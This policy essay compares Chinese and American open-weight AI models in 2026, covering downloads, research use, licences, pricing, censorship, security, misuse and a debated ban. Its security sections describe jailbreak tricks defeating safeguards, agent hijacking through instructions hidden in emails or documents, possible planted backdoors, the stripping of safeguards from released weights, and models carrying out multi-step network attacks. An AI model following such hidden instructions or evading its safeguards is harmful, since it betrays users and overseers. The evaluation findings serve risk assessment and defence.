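In August 2026, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Meta released Muse Glimmer, both open models with about 30 billion parameters. By 30 November, when Hugging Face's autumn report came out (Reynolds and colleagues, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, 2026), Nemotron had 2.44 million downloads and Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million, according to ifeng (凤凰网科技), in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

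As a rough comparison, the tenth-ranked model in that size group had about 1.45 million downloads after 90 days in Lambert and Brand's spring data. The two American models were around 110 days old when the autumn report came out, so Nvidia's would score at most about 1.7 and Meta's about 0.9. Neither comes close to gpt-oss-120b's success. Qwen3.5-35B, a Chinese model of similar size, had 12.7 million downloads after only 60 days.

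Nemotron 4 Super and the other American models released in late autumn are therefore too new to judge this way. Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard*, which tracks downloads and derivatives daily for the United States, China and the European Union, should show within a few months whether they are changing the trend. Llama kept its lead in total downloads for about nine months after DeepSeek V3 overtook the best American open models in quality, so even a very successful American model would need time to close the gap in downloads.

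## Whether the Chinese lead matters for research, standards and American influence

More AI papers now mention Chinese open models than American ones. That fits Lambert's prediction that research would move onto Chinese models, but it is much harder to show that the shift harms the United States. The clearest danger from these models is that criminals can use them for hacking, and stronger American open models would add to that danger.

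### Research

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works or to try a new way of training it. Academics can't get the weights of Claude or GPT, and few universities can afford to train a large model of their own. Lambert argues in the memo that academic research matters because companies focus mostly on their next model, while academics work on ideas that may take ten years to become useful.

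In August 2026 Lambert published a count of the models mentioned in more than 500,000 papers on arXiv, the website where AI researchers post much of their work. In 2024 about 30% of papers mentioned an American open model and 10% a Chinese one. The Chinese share has since risen to about 40%, while the American share has hardly moved, at 25–30%. A paper can mention both, so researchers seem to have added Chinese models without dropping American ones.

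A mention doesn't prove that the research depended on the model. The researchers may have trained it, used it to grade another model's answers, or only listed it in a comparison. Part of the rise could also come from Chinese researchers publishing more rather than from Americans switching models.

The evidence of dependence is better in one field, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks a model's answers, for example to maths problems, and training rewards the correct ones. Lambert wrote in the Interconnects memo that researchers had done most of this work on Qwen because it was strong at maths and code.

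*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, shows how this can go wrong. Rewarding a Qwen maths model for correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points, but rewarding it at random still raised the score by 21.4 points. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised the score. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers often failed to improve Llama and Olmo models.

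The authors suspected that Qwen had learned useful habits in its original training, such as working through a problem in computer code, and that almost any reward brought them out. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have credited it with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

This is a good argument for testing ideas on several families of models and for knowing what data went into them. It is weaker as an argument about China, because an American model with secret training data would have caused the same trouble if everyone had used it. Llama and Olmo were a useful check because they were different, and Olmo served as one without being close to the best open model.

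### Why the maker's country might matter

Anyone can download Qwen, so it isn't obvious what an American student loses by using it. Lambert answers that sharing a technology wins its maker attention and goodwill. Alibaba can also use methods developed on Qwen more easily than companies with different models can.

But other countries benefit from published research too. Google published the Transformer, and Chinese labs built on it. American labs have since benefited from DeepSeek's openness, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising two techniques that are now standard in leading models. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each word or piece of a word. The other is having the model reason step by step before it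 answers.

A stronger reason to care is that researchers rely on a model's maker for the next model. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping praised open source in July but also called for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

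Existing copies would keep working after such a decision, so American research would continue but gradually fall behind. American companies can also stop publishing, as Meta did for a time after Llama 4. Researchers are safest with several suppliers, as Lambert argued about relying on Meta.

### Standards and licences

Lambert says very little in the memo about technical standards. He warns that "stronger habits" could make people slow to adopt American models later, but doesn't explain how a popular model would become a standard. Luong goes further and warns that the United States could lose the ability to set standards and norms for AI.

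One is through software. When a design becomes popular, programmers write tools to run it efficiently, and the next lab to use that design benefits from their work. This favours labs that adopt the popular design, which American labs can do too.

Chips matter more because they bring in far more money. If Chinese labs designed their models to run best on Chinese chips, popular models could help sell those chips abroad. For now, Chinese models are helping sell American chips, since Nvidia and AMD adapt many of them for their hardware.

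Licences are the one part of the standards question on which Lambert makes a definite claim, that Chinese terms are more permissive. The terms that Lambert listed in his Harvard lecture no longer divide neatly by country:

| Model | Country | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | Companies that sell access need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue; the largest users must display the model's name |
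| GLM-5.3 | China | Companies above $10 billion need a security review |
| Muse Spark Open | US | Companies that sell access need a separate agreement above $20 million; Meta also restricts some uses and requires a "Built with Muse" label |
| Gemma 4 | US | Apache 2.0, with hardly any conditions |

Most large Chinese models still have permissive licences and most large American ones don't, so Lambert's claim holds on average, though not for some of the strongest models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June but added conditions to the licence for GLM-5.3 in August.

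The House committees see such changes as Chinese companies beginning to charge for a dependence they created. That may be right, but Meta and Moonshot chose the same $20 million threshold. A simpler explanation is that neither wants other companies to sell its model for less than it does. The new terms also don't apply to older models, so a company can keep using GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence.

### Influence

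The memo has only a few sentences on influence. Lambert writes that open models bring their makers "subtle soft power", and he mentions worries about dumping, censorship and backdoors without examining them. Others have since made the case in more detail. Osaji argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) that China wants to lead through wide use of cheap, exportable models, whether or not it has the most powerful one. Williams warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the American strategy of pursuing the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

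It is less clear what China gains from these users. According to Luong, wide use helps Chinese labs improve their models, which then attract more users. This effect must be fairly weak for downloaded models, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines sends nothing back to Alibaba unless it publishes its work.

Luong's other loop seems stronger. Chinese factories put cheap open models into robots and logistics, and the data they collect may help train better systems. Luong points out that American chip controls do little to prevent this. But it would happen even if nobody in America used Qwen, so matching China's downloads wouldn't prevent it either.

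The case that the Chinese lead matters for American influence is most convincing where people can't count on access to American closed models. In June 2026 Lambert and Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that a government action had just barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign company can't lose access this way to a model it has already downloaded. A strong American open model could therefore win users who would hesitate to depend on Claude or GPT.

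The United States still has large advantages in spending, computing power and revenue. Luong reports that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025. One estimate for China's main cloud providers was under $40 billion, though another put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computing power to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions that year.

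These advantages don't guarantee that American companies will keep their customers. The American start-up Lindy moved its AI assistant from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money, according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. Switches like this take revenue from closed American labs, but they also show that a company can change models fairly easily, which makes lasting dependence on a Chinese model less likely.

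### Dumping

Dumping means selling exports below cost to drive competitors out. Chinese models are cheap. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Intelligence Index, cost $4.81. Luong adds that some Chinese regions have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relying on state support to stay in business.

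Prices are also low because Chinese labs have had to economise on computing and their customers at home are less willing to pay for software. A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use if it needs more tokens to finish a task. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025).

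The comparison with dumping is also weaker for open weights than for steel or solar panels. A company that drives out its competitors can then raise its prices, but Alibaba can't raise the price of a model that any hosting company may already offer. It could charge more only for its next model, which would work if American labs had given up on open models by then, but the releases of late 2026 suggest they haven't.

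### Censorship and security

CAISI's tests confirm that Chinese models repeat government positions, to an extent that depends on the language. In late 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured what share of the Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model was hardly censored in Spanish or Arabic. Repeating government positions matters a good deal in a chatbot that answers history questions in Chinese, but very little in software that sorts invoices.

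The early security results were worse. NIST (2025), the agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working. The DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow the hidden instructions.

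Newer Chinese models have done better. In July 2026, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI designed for it longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American ones. In the tests of safeguards and hijacking, the American models had the extra protections that their makers run around them, so part of the difference comes from comparing open models with closed ones. A new American open model might have many of the same weaknesses.

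None of these results shows a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model's maker has planted and can trigger later. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may not detect one. That risk is a fair reason to keep Chinese models out of a power grid's control systems, but it isn't evidence that any existing model has a backdoor. The fully open models Lambert prefers would help, since outsiders could at least inspect their training data.

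The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that models are even harder to remove because developers rename them and build them into other products. Their report examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees are right that companies often don't know which models their suppliers use. But replacing a model doesn't require physical work on equipment, and most of these uses are easier to change than a phone network.

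### Misuse of released weights

The most serious objection to Lambert's remedy is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The maker of a closed model can block a criminal's account or fix a weak safeguard. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, at a cost the House committees put at a few thousand dollars in computing.

By the summer of 2026 the strongest open models had become useful for hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, so these figures exaggerate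 what any of the models could do to a well-run company.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, found that the model could build complete attacks by itself and that simple tricks usually defeated its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for such work.

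The House committees also cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and apparently didn't need GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking.

An American release wouldn't necessarily make matters worse. If criminals can already download GLM-5.3, a weaker American model adds little to what they can do. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that America should lead in developing safer open models. But the memo's goal is for America to have the best open models in the world, and a model that is better than the others may also be better at hacking. Making it safer would help only if its safeguards were hard to remove, or if it gave defenders more help than attackers.

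Lambert argues that openness helps safety because many more researchers can study how models behave and how they fail. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), he also recommends an article by Brand, his co-author on the ATOM Report, on how often people get round the safeguards of closed models. Both points are fair, but a closed model's maker can respond when people get round its safeguards, and much safety research doesn't need the strongest model. Lambert's original plan, for fully open models about two years behind the best, would have served that research with far less risk.

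He also lists a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, which he says showed that open language models added very little to documented risks. The paper was more cautious, and concluded that there was too little research to judge the added risk for several kinds of misuse. The models of the time also couldn't carry out a 32-step attack on a network.

Open models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the lag would also limit the danger of an open model seizing control, provided that the closed models about six months ahead were safe. In July the British institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, according to Hedlin. The House committees say that six months is no longer a safe assumption. Even a six-month lag helps only if defenders use it, and many organisations take longer than that to update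 their software.

### The debate over a ban

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Officials discussed the idea again in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, along with security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A listing may have limited effect, since Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and Americans can still download its GLM models.

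Nvidia and 24 other companies responded with a letter supporting open weights. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the signatories sold a closed frontier model and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Both sides have money at stake, because free models benefit chip makers and cloud companies but compete directly with what the closed labs sell.

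Lambert opposes a ban, although his warnings about Chinese models could help justify one. In July he predicted that vague federal oversight might soon lead to a clash over the most advanced open models, or a ban on them. A rule based on a model's capabilities rather than its origin would also apply to American models.

By mid-October the US government had neither imposed a general ban nor blacklisted more Chinese labs over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers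 to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

Congress has moved closer to Lambert's position. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The first group of recommendations in the House committees' report is headed "Build the American Alternative". Eleven days before Amazon released Ergo, the committees found that the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance.

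A ban on Chinese models would do the most harm where Lambert is right that American researchers depend on them. Those researchers would lose access to new versions of the models they use, while researchers elsewhere kept it. Good American replacements would reduce that harm, and could also make a ban easier to pass.
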